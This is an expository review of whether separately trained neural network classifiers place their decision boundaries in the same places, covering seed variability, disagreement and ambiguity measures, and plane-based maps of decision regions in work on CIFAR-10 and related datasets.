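# Do independently trained neural networks share decision boundaries, and can boundary regions serve as reference points?

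## Decision boundaries, training runs and what a reference point must do

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes. A neural network classifier has a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Its boundary results from training, which adjusts the weights step by step until the network labels a collection of examples well. Two networks that learn from the same examples, but with different random choices during training, usually agree on most new inputs, though their decision boundaries may lie in different places.

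How far those surfaces coincide matters to anyone who wants to put inputs near a boundary to some further use. A benchmark designer might pick test items on the edge between two classes. An engineer might explain a decision by showing the nearest input that would have got another label, or might try to recognise a copied model by its answers close to its boundary. Each of them treats an input, or a set of inputs, as a reference point: something whose relation to the boundary should stay the same from one model to the next. (For recognising copies, "the next" means the next copy, and an independently trained model had better differ.)

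### Classifiers, scores and margins

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and returns a score for each class. The label it assigns is the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $n$ is 3,072 and every possible photograph of this size is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

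Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score:

$$D = \{x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) = \max_k f_k(x) \text{ for some } i \neq j\}$$

*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines the boundary between two classes as all inputs where their scores are equal, without requiring those scores to be the maximum. This larger set includes inputs where both classes score 0.1 and a third scores 0.8, so the predicted label doesn't change there.

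The decision boundary divides the input space into decision regions, which are connected sets of inputs that share a label. The boundary between two neighbouring regions is usually a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The shortest step from an input to that surface meets it at a right angle, as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) derives from the definition. Each boundary point therefore has a direction as well as a position.

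The length of this shortest step is the input's margin. It is easy to confuse with the score margin, the gap between the two highest scores. If the scores were linear functions of the input, the margin would equal

$$\frac{|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|},$$

the score gap divided by its steepness. Two networks can therefore show the same score margin at an input and have their boundaries at quite different distances from it. Real networks are not linear, and computing their exact margins is intractable. Mickisch and colleagues approximated them with an algorithm known as DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of that linear stand-in, and repeats until the network's label changes. The resulting distance is an upper bound, since a shorter way across may exist.

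### Why the boundary must be sampled

Mapping the whole boundary is infeasible. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) shows that a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and $100^n$ in $n$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input dimensions, that is $10^{6144}$ points.

Flattening the space onto a page does not help much either. As Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, point out, a projection can put distant points on the same spot, it distorts distances, and it offers no way back from the picture to the original inputs. A flat slice through the space keeps its distances honest, at the price of showing only that slice. (One line of work compares networks on slices through triplets of images, with a reproducibility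 score, the share of points to which two networks give the same label.)

The remaining option is to sample the boundary. The basic method starts from a real image, moves in some direction until the label changes, and then repeatedly halves the interval around the change until it locates the crossing closely enough. The result depends heavily on which directions are chosen. Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, searched around each for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, and then sampled 100 random directions in the space they spanned. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. Mickisch and colleagues had argued that the boundary is near in a few directions and farther away in most. The two findings are compatible, because 50 directions are still very few compared with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10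 image.

Burfitt and colleagues instead scatter random points over a chosen part of the input space and estimate what share lies within a short distance of the boundary. This share is roughly proportional to the boundary's size. They propose doing this separately over the whole input space, near the training data, and near points between classes. A claim that two networks "share a boundary" also needs to be limited to a region, since it can only concern the part of the boundary that was sampled.

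### Recipes, runs and sources of randomness

A training recipe is everything that defines a training procedure except its random choices: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimizer that adjusts the weights, and all other settings. Each execution of the recipe is a run, which produces one trained network. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator and so determines the run's random choices. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) treats each run as a draw from a probability distribution that the recipe defines. On this view, the trained network's decision boundary is also a random draw.

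*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists several sources of randomness in training. The program sets the weights to random numbers before training starts. It then works through the examples in shuffled order, in small batches, and adjusts the weights after each batch. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. Data augmentation randomly alters the examples, such as by mirroring or cropping a photograph. Some recipes also disable random parts of the network at each step, a technique called dropout.

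Hardware arithmetic is the least obvious source. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digit. When a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, the total therefore depends on the order in which the partial sums are combined, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains. No seed controls that order. Summers and Dinneen could only switch the effect off, which reduced speed by about 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all other randomness fixed, runs on an ordinary processor made identical predictions, while on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 steps and the final predictions differed noticeably.

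Summers and Dinneen found that each source of variation alone makes runs differ about as much as all of them together. For each source, they trained 100 small image networks on CIFAR-10, varying only that source. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when the initial weights varied, 10.6% when data order varied, 10.7% when augmentation varied and 10.5% when hardware arithmetic varied. When everything varied at once, they disagreed on 10.7%.

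The effect of varying a single source of randomness seems to depend on training length. Jordan found that after 64 epochs, varying one source produced nearly the same spread in accuracy as varying all of them, with standard deviations of 0.158 and 0.160 percentage points. After four epochs, one source produced a smaller spread than all of them together, 0.38 against 0.45. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) reports contradictory findings from earlier work, in which one group found initial weights more influential than batch order and another found the reverse. Differences in training length may explain some of this disagreement.

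More recent measurements outside image classification mostly fit this pattern. For a language model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss (the error measure that training reduces) of 0.0082 when both the initialization and the data order varied, and of 0.0076 and 0.0072 when only one of them did. Each figure comes from only five models, so the small differences mean little. *The FID Lottery* (2026) finds that the contributions of initial weights, data order and training noise also overlap instead of adding up in an image generator. However, a control in which 24 retrainings shared every seed indicated that hardware arithmetic did not account for the spread in that study. Summers and Dinneen's finding that rounding alone causes as much variation as a new seed therefore holds for their classifiers but should not be assumed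 to hold for all networks.

A single run is thus weak evidence about its recipe. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) accordingly treat a recipe's performance as a distribution, using 18,600 runs with 100 seeds per experiment. But they measure performance, and two networks can perform equally well with their boundaries in different places.

### Two classifiers that agree on the data

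A small example makes the point exactly. Suppose there are two classes, whose inputs have a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with variance 1 on every axis. The first class has its mean at +3 on the first axis, the second at −3, and on all other axes both means are zero. Classifier A looks only at the first axis and chooses the first class when $x_1 > 0$. Classifier B tilts by 30 degrees towards the second axis and chooses the first class when

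$$x_1 \cos 30° + x_2 \sin 30° > 0.$$

A misclassifies an input when it falls more than three standard deviations from its class mean towards the other side, which happens about 0.14% of the time. The class means are only $3\cos 30° \approx 2.6$ standard deviations from B's boundary, measured along B's tilted direction, so B's error rate is about 0.47%. With two classes, A and B can disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so they agree on at least 99.4% of the data.

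A point on A's boundary has a first coordinate of zero, so its distance from B's boundary is $|x_2| \sin 30°$, or half the absolute value of its second coordinate. If that coordinate has a standard normal distribution, its average absolute value is 0.8, and the average distance is 0.4. This is small compared with the typical margin under B, 2.6, and could be good enough for finding inputs that are unusually close to the boundary. But it is a large error for anything that must lie exactly on the boundary. B gives half of these points one label and half the other, and the distance between the two boundaries grows without limit as $|x_2|$ increases.

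This is possible because few inputs lie between the classes. Only about 0.4% fall within 0.4 of A's boundary. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) analysed a similar example, in which a flat boundary tilts towards a direction where the data hardly vary. They derive the share of labels that the tilt changes when the data follow a single normal distribution centred on the boundary. With a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of labels. With equal variances, by the same formula, a tilt of 30 degrees from upright changes one label in six. The boundary can move this far while changing few labels only if there is a gap between the classes or a direction in which the data vary little.

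In thousands of dimensions, a classifier can also tilt in many directions. A classifier C that tilts by 30 degrees towards the third axis has the same error rate as B, but their boundaries meet at an angle of about 41 degrees.

So two runs can agree on the data and still place the boundary differently where data are sparse. Common measures of difference between runs can fail to detect this. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate it with two curves that separate the same classes with equal accuracy. The curves disagree on points that fall between them, so the measured disagreement depends on how much data lies there. Lei and colleagues define the variability of the decision boundary as the probability that two runs label a data point differently. By that measure, A and B are nearly identical.

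Real networks show something similar when the inputs change. Jordan estimated that, across 1,000 networks trained with the same recipe, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.034 percentage points on the kind of photographs used for training, but 0.257 on sketches of the same sorts of object. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same weakness across many practical applications, where an arbitrary seed determines important aspects of a model's decisions. These results concern labels on unfamiliar data and do not locate any boundary. The two-classifier example also does not prove that the boundaries of trained networks tilt at random. A recipe may well favour certain boundaries among the many that fit its data, and how strongly it does so has to be measured.

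### Three tests for a reference point

Three questions determine whether a point on or near the boundary of one network can be used with another.

1. Is the point near the boundary of a fresh run?
2. Does that boundary separate the same two classes?
3. Does the label change in the same direction of input space?

The natural way to judge whether a point is near a network's decision boundary is to compare its margin with those of ordinary test images under the same network. By that standard, a point from A's boundary is near B's, because its margin under B is 0.4, compared with 2.6 for ordinary test images. A stricter user would set a tolerance in advance and might reject the point.

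With only two classes, every boundary point lies between the same pair, but with ten, a point between "cat" and "dog" in one network may lie between "cat" and "frog" in another. It would still be a boundary point in both networks, but a benchmark item or explanation that relied on the contrast with dogs would be wrong about the second.

The shortest path across A's boundary runs along the first axis, and the shortest path across B's runs 30 degrees away from it. Moving far enough in A's direction still crosses B's boundary, but at a different place. If the angle were 90 degrees, moving in A's direction would never get any closer to B's boundary. A point can therefore meet the requirement for nearness but fail the one for direction. This matters most for an explanation, because it describes the change that would alter the label.

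All three questions concern a single fresh run. A weaker, statistical version requires only that the average behaviour repeats from one large batch of runs to the next. If a recipe's runs all tilt by 30 degrees, each towards a random direction at right angles to the first axis, then for almost any point on A's boundary, the next run's label is unpredictable, but about half the runs in any large batch will choose each class.

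In Jordan's data, for example, 36.2% of 60,000 networks trained with one recipe labelled a particular CIFAR-10 test image correctly. If another 1,000 were trained, their share should be within about three percentage points of that figure. Whether such shares also match the chance of being right is a separate question, called calibration across runs. Geometric averages can be repeatable too. Paiton and colleagues got consistent measurements of boundary curvature from different seeds, but this does not establish whether the boundaries lie in the same place. A stable share of votes may be enough for comparing recipes, but the owner of a particular network cannot use it to determine how that network will label an image.

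## How often repeated runs disagree on test examples

The simplest way to compare two trained networks is to measure their pairwise disagreement, which is the share of test inputs they label differently. Companies that retrain and replace models in service call this churn. Measuring it requires only the networks' predicted labels, so researchers can do it for thousands of runs at a time.

### One recipe, 60,000 runs

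In 2023 Jordan trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for four different lengths of time: 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs. He repeated each training 60,000 times, changed only the seed, and stored the label that every network gave to each of the 10,000 test images. The 0-epoch networks are untrained and do no better than chance on average. Accuracy varied across the runs as follows, in percentage points:

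| Training length | Standard deviation of accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, and a few seeds got above 95%. Picking one of those seeds looks worthwhile, because for most of this benchmark's history less than one point separated the two best methods.

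Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and compared each network's accuracy on both, to see whether runs that score well on some images also score well on others. After short training, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this correlation had almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, and the best run on the first half did not beat that average.

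A lucky seed scores well because of the particular images in the test set. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images of the same kind would have a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points across fully trained runs, compared with 0.52 points after four epochs. Fully trained runs of this recipe are about equally accurate, but they can still misclassify different images.

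### The per-example error rate

The stored labels also give each test image's per-example error rate, $\varepsilon$, which is the share of runs that misclassify it. Of the fully trained networks, 36.2% classified test image 776, the earlier example, correctly, so its error rate is 63.8%. For image 796, 60.7% were correct, so its error rate is 39.3%.

For two fresh runs, the probability that exactly one of them labels an image correctly is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. For image 776 this is

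$$2 \times 0.638 \times 0.362 \approx 0.46,$$

close to the 0.50 that two coin tosses would give. The runs disagree on this image even more often than that, since with ten classes both can be wrong in different ways.

A network's chance of classifying image 796 correctly appears not to depend on whether it gets image 776 right. If the two events were independent, $0.362 \times 0.607$, or 21.97%, of the networks should get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Jordan checked all nearly 50 million pairs of test images this way and found only five that depart from independence by more than two percentage points.

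If errors are independent, a run's test accuracy behaves like the average of $n$ coin tosses, each with its own bias, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For the 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. For the 4-epoch networks, it predicts 0.22, far below the observed 0.56. So briefly trained networks differ in overall quality, and most of that difference disappears with further training.

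The same formula also gives the rate at which runs with similar accuracy disagree. A standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points on 10,000 images means that $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ averages about 0.021. One of two runs is therefore right and the other wrong on about 4.2% of the images, or 420 of them. Each run is right on roughly half of these, so their total numbers of correct answers usually differ by only about 20.

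The 4.2% figure is also well below the 10.5% of images on which two runs would disagree if every image had the average error rate of 5.6%. Most errors must therefore fall on a minority of images that many runs get wrong.

In a separate experiment with 128 epochs of training, Jordan measured pairwise disagreement directly and got 5.19%, which includes the images that both networks get wrong in different ways. Summers and Dinneen's 10.7%, from another recipe on the same test images, is twice as high, so no single number describes "the" disagreement on CIFAR-10. (Theory can explain, under a calibration condition, why disagreement tends to lie close to the error rate.)

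Errors on different test images are nearly independent across runs, so knowing how a new network labels one contested image barely helps predict how it will label another. This suggests that differences between fully trained runs are mostly local, at least around the test images. If some seeds moved the whole boundary between cats and dogs towards the dogs, those runs would label more cats and fewer dogs correctly. The gains and losses might cancel in total accuracy, but they would produce correlated errors in pairs of cat and dog images, and sizeable correlations of this kind are almost absent.

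### Where runs differ in quality

Jordan reports two exceptions to this pattern. One is that accuracy varies more between runs when the test images differ in kind from the training images. The standard deviations of accuracy given earlier, 0.034 points for familiar photographs and 0.257 for sketches, come from networks he trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard deviation was 0.071 on a newer collection built to resemble ImageNet, and 0.179 and 0.181 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, which deliberately depart from it.

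A run's accuracy on one type of unfamiliar image mostly doesn't predict its accuracy on another. Runs that did well on sketches also did somewhat better on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like pictures ($R^2 = 0.14$). For every other pair of collections, accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on the other.

The other exception is fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network on a new task) when it is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. He estimates that accuracy on fresh data has a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The larger model's best and worst runs differed by more than 15 points in test accuracy. Trying several random seeds and keeping the best run makes sense for the larger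 model, but for the smaller one it mostly selects for luck on the validation set.

Setting the learning rate (the size of each training step) too high has a similar but milder effect. When Jordan doubled the best learning rate for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance on fresh data rose fivefold.

The exception for unfamiliar inputs matters here because points on a decision boundary are often unfamiliar inputs. For example, a search algorithm may alter a photograph until its label changes, or two photographs may be blended, and neither result is a real photograph. Errors are nearly independent on ordinary test images, but they may not be on inputs like these.

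### Disagreement across recipes

Jordan studied one recipe in great detail. A year earlier, Lei and colleagues had compared many recipes with fewer runs each. They call their measure "algorithm decision boundary variability" and define it as

$$AV = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(T(f_\theta,x) \neq T(f_{\theta'},x)\big)\big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two runs, $T$ is the label that a network assigns to the input $x$, and the bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree. In spite of its name, the measure contains no boundary point, no distance and no direction. It is the pairwise disagreement, averaged over inputs and over pairs of runs.

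In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues used three network architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They trained each combination ten times in each of three ways: normally, without data augmentation, and with adversarial training, which alters each training image in the most damaging way within a small radius and trains on the result. As inputs, they used 100,000 artificial images from a generator trained to imitate each dataset, so that they were not limited to the 10,000 test images.

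Settings with higher test accuracy had lower disagreement between runs. The widest of the three architectures had the highest accuracy and the lowest disagreement, and removing data augmentation increased disagreement. In further experiments, disagreement and test error both fell as training continued and as the training set grew from 2,000 to 50,000 images.

Lei and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels, identical in every run, and trained for 500 epochs. Test error fell, rose and fell again, and disagreement between runs did the same, most clearly on one of the two datasets. The researchers suggest that runs diverge while they are fitting the wrong labels, and that the influence of those labels later fades.

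They also tried using the measure to choose among 50 network designs without labelled test data. The rank correlation between disagreement and accuracy exceeded 0.9 in magnitude. They describe this correlation as positive, which would mean that designs whose runs disagree more are more accurate. That contradicts all their other results, and they probably meant to write "test error" instead of "accuracy".

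Training recipes with the same average accuracy can still differ in how much their runs disagree. Jordan weakened his CIFAR-10 recipe in two separate ways, by leaving out either data augmentation or 80% of the training images. Each change lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, but test accuracy varied 3.5 times as much between runs without augmentation as between runs with less data. Letting many networks vote raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation and only to 89.8% with less data, which suggests that the networks without augmentation shared fewer of their mistakes.

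The results on adversarial training show most clearly why the name "boundary variability" is misleading. Adversarial training is meant to push the boundary at least a set distance away from the training images, but Lei and colleagues found that it sharply increased disagreement between runs. If it works as intended, each network keeps its boundary farther from the training images while the networks agree less about other images. The increased disagreement doesn't show that the networks' boundaries moved farther apart.

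The artificial images may also raise the measured disagreement, because a generator can produce pictures that fall between two classes more often than a camera does, and runs will disagree more on such pictures. The comparison between recipes is less affected, since every recipe for a dataset was tested on the same pictures.

The same work also measures how well a network trained on part of the data reproduces the labels assigned by one trained on all of it. When the full training set was larger, a small, carefully chosen part of it reproduced those labels more closely. Enough data therefore seems to settle some of the predictions that would otherwise vary with the random seed.

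### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Averages over pairs of runs say little to a person whose loan or parole depends on one model. For that purpose researchers use two measures of predictive multiplicity, the existence of models with nearly equal accuracy that give different predictions for the same individual input. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, begin with a baseline classifier $h_0$ and the set $S_\epsilon$ of all classifiers of the same type whose error rate on the training data is at most $\epsilon$ higher. They then define

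$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)],$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Ambiguity is the share of examples whose predicted label would change under at least one competing classifier. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predicted label would change under any single competing classifier. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum.

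An example from Marx and colleagues shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. The data have two features, each either 0 or 1, with 25 points at each of the four combinations. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is 1. No straight line separates the classes, and the four best linear classifiers each get a different corner wrong, for 75% accuracy. Any two of them disagree on the two corners that one of them gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. But one of the four mislabels each point while the other three label it correctly, so ambiguity is 100%.

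Two-class classifiers disagree only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most $2R + \epsilon$ if the baseline has error rate $R$. The example reaches this limit. This limit does not apply to ambiguity, because different competitors can change different labels.

Marx and colleagues studied linear classifiers on COMPAS, an American dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They found one that was 1% less accurate than the best classifier but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, the prediction depended on which of the similarly accurate classifiers was used.

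These are worst cases, because Marx and colleagues used integer programming, an exact optimization method, to search the entire set of linear classifiers for those that conflict most with the baseline. Ordinary training runs might never produce those classifiers. Nobody can search all neural networks of a given design this way, so researchers collect a pool of runs and look for conflicts within it. This can miss competing models, and it makes the measured ambiguity depend on the size of the pool.

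Suppose 1% of runs mislabel a certain image and the rest get it right. Two randomly chosen runs then disagree on it about 2% of the time. The chance that at least one run mislabels it is 63% among 100 runs, and among 1,000 runs it is almost certain. Adding runs can raise ambiguity but never lower it, while the expected pairwise disagreement stays the same. Ambiguity figures for neural networks therefore mean little unless the number of runs is reported.

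Many models return a probability with, or instead of, a label. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures to these models by counting an example when its estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. The paper also interprets ambiguity as the share of cases a system would have to leave undecided if it abstained wherever competing models conflict.

### Two pools from 2026

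Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured ambiguity in pools of neural networks. The Rashomon effect is an older name for the existence of many equally good models, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For each setting they trained 100 networks and varied the initial weights, the order of the data, the dropout, or all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best, at most three percentage points, and counted a test example as ambiguous if any two of those disagreed about it. (This amounts to the definition with a baseline as long as the baseline belongs to the pool.)

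Ambiguity reached about 50% for a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, where accuracy averaged about 86%. It typically stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, where accuracy averaged about 93%. The 50% figure is consistent with Jordan's disagreement of 5%, because his networks were more accurate and one differing prediction among as many as 100 networks is enough to make an image ambiguous.

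Ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, so adding less accurate networks to the pool produced few new conflicts. Apicella and colleagues also measured the share of network pairs that disagreed on each test example. Disagreement was spread across much of the test set on the two image datasets but confined to a small group of examples on several of the others.

They also trained small networks on three datasets of tabular measurements, such as features of spoken letters. On these datasets, varying the initial weights produced the most ambiguity, even though it often left the fewest networks within the tolerance. On Fashion-MNIST the source of randomness hardly mattered, much as Summers and Dinneen had found for CIFAR-10. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for this difference is unclear, since the tabular and image experiments used different architectures as well as different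 data. The work is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports much less disagreement. It studies a system that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk that a released person will return to prison for a new crime. The models are scoring rules, not neural networks. Each adds up whole-number points for a person's characteristics and predicts a return to prison when the total reaches a threshold. Singh and Castillo ran a search with ten seeds to assemble 78 rules with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups of people, then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019.

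Two random rules from this pool agreed on 91% of cases, so pairwise disagreement was 9%. For the same people, all 78 rules agreed on nearly 70% of cases, so ambiguity was about 30%.

Accuracy alone would not have guaranteed this much agreement. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on the agreement in any pool of two-class models. If $r$ of $K$ models misclassify a case, then $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree on it, and total disagreement is largest when the errors are spread evenly over all cases. For 78 models that err on 35% of cases, roughly the error rate of the rules the search started from, the limit is about 54% agreement. Agreement could reach 91% because the rules mostly misclassified the same people, just as Jordan's networks made most of their errors on the same images.

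Disagreement was concentrated among people whose total, averaged over the pool, was close to the threshold. For a linear rule, the gap between total and threshold is proportional to the distance from the boundary, so this result links disagreement to closeness to the boundary. But the rules gave quite different weights to the same characteristics. The pool was also limited to rules in which a rise in a risk factor never lowered the score and differences in error rates between groups were nearly the lowest. Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions may have reduced disagreement. Their 91% can't serve as an estimate for image networks, where the score gap doesn't reliably indicate distance from the boundary.

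### Language models trained with several seeds

A language model acts as a classifier when it answers a multiple-choice question. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared such answers across 50 models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the models trained on the same English text for the same number of steps. The seed determined the initial weights and how the text was shuffled and packed into batches.

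They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of equal answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, each model's agreement with the first seed of its size was about 0.5. If the models chose each of four options equally often, an agreement of 0.5 would mean that they gave different answers on 37.5% of questions.

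Accuracy varied much less between runs. On the four tasks where all the models did better than guessing, van der Wal and colleagues found two runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. Both were among the largest models, and both had spikes in training error.

Surprisingly, agreement between seeds peaked early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each model with its own final version and found that this agreement kept rising from step 10,000 to the end. So each run settled on answers that partly differed from those of other runs. The early peak may occur because language models rely mainly on word frequencies early in training, as earlier research found, and these frequencies are nearly the same for every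 seed.

These models may differ from image networks, whose disagreement fell with training, because their tasks are harder. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, and on several of the benchmarks even the largest did no better than guessing. When a model scores two options almost equally, a small change can flip its answer. van der Wal and colleagues mention ten larger models, with seven billion weights each, that another group trained with different seeds, but the checkpoints were not public. We can't tell from these 50 runs how far the agreement of 0.5 would rise in a much more capable model.

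### What label counts leave out

All of these measures record only which side of a boundary an input falls on. Two recipes could each produce runs that label an image correctly 36.2% of the time, like image 776, even if the boundary always passes very close to the image in runs of recipe P and far from it in runs of recipe Q. The image would be an excellent reference point for P, because it is close to every boundary, and a poor one for Q. Its error rate and its contribution to ambiguity would still be the same for both.

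Unanimous labels are no more informative, because they don't show how close an image is to the boundary. If the boundary were in exactly the same position in every run, an image just to one side of it would get the same label every time. That image would be the best possible reference point, but counting labels would not distinguish it from the easiest images in the test set.

The counts also don't show which way the boundary faces, or whether two classes that different runs assign to the same image share a border near it. If one run answers "cat" and another answers "dog", each might have a region of "frog" between the two. Test images are also scattered thinly through the input space, so most of the boundary lies where no predicted labels have been collected. Finding it requires moving away from the test images and recording where the predicted label changes.

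## Decision regions mapped on planes between images

To see the boundary away from the test images, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, took planes through the input space, each containing three CIFAR-10 training images. They mapped a network's decision regions by recording the label it gives at every point of a grid on the plane, then compared the maps of different networks point by point. They concluded that runs of the same architecture have strongly similar boundaries. Their numbers support this if the similarity is judged against that between different architectures, but much less if it is judged against a boundary that stays the same in every run.

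### From three images to a score

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be three images. The difference $v = x_2 - x_1$ is the direction from the first image to the second. The plane also needs a direction at right angles to $v$, which comes from the third image:

$$w = (x_3 - x_1) - \frac{(x_3 - x_1)\cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v.$$

Every point on the plane then has the form $x_1 + \alpha v + \beta w$. The first image is at $\alpha = \beta = 0$, the second at $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, and the third somewhere on the line $\beta = 1$. Both coordinates run from −0.1 to 1.1, so the map extends a little beyond the images. The range of $\alpha$ is wider if the third image would otherwise fall outside the map. Points inside the triangle are weighted averages of the three images, and the point in the middle is one third of each.

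The grid has 50 points along each side, or 2,500 in all. For each pair of networks, Somepalli and colleagues drew 500 triplets of images, so each network labelled 1.25 million points. The reproducibility score is their rate of agreement on these points:

$$R(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{|\{x \in S_T : f(x;\theta_1) = f(x;\theta_2)\}|}{|S_T|}\right],$$

where $T$ is a triplet, $S_T$ is its grid of points, and $f(x;\theta)$ is the label that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to $x$.

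Suppose that on one plane the first network labels 1,000 points "airplane", 900 "frog" and 600 "bird". The second network puts the border between frog and bird in a different place, which changes 300 labels. It also has a region of 100 "automobile" points that the first network labels "airplane". The two networks agree on 2,100 of the 2,500 points, so their score on this plane is 84%. The score compares labels point by point, so two networks that each label 900 points "frog" would not score higher for that if the points were in different places.

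The paper calls this score "intersection over union", but the formula divides by the number of grid points, so it gives the share of points that receive the same label. One minus the score is therefore the pairwise disagreement on plane points. A true intersection over union would count each disputed point twice in the denominator, once for each label, and the example would score 2,100 out of 2,900, or 72%.

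### Why the planes pass through photographs

Almost every point in a 3,072-dimensional pixel space is an image of noise. Somepalli and colleagues also plotted planes through images whose pixels they had shuffled or drawn at random, and found large, uniform regions with few boundaries. One architecture, DenseNet, labelled all the random-pixel images "bird", while a vision transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile". A reproducibility score on such planes would mostly measure whether two networks have the same default class.

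They support this observation with a theorem about smooth networks. Let $f$ be a network's score for one class, between 0 and 1, and let every pixel value also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the score cannot change too quickly:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}\,\|x - y\|.$$

Then, for an image $x$ of random pixels, $f(x)$ lies within $t$ of its median value with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{L\,e^{-\pi n t^2/L^2}}{\pi t \sqrt{n}}.$$

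(The published statement has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but the proof's starting inequality gives only $\pi$.) The proof uses the fact that any set filling half of a high-dimensional cube has nearly all of the rest of the cube within a short distance of it. Half of all images have scores at or below the median, so nearly every other image is close to one of these. A smooth score cannot rise much over a short distance, so few images have scores far above the median. The same argument, applied to the images at or above the median, shows that few have scores far below it.

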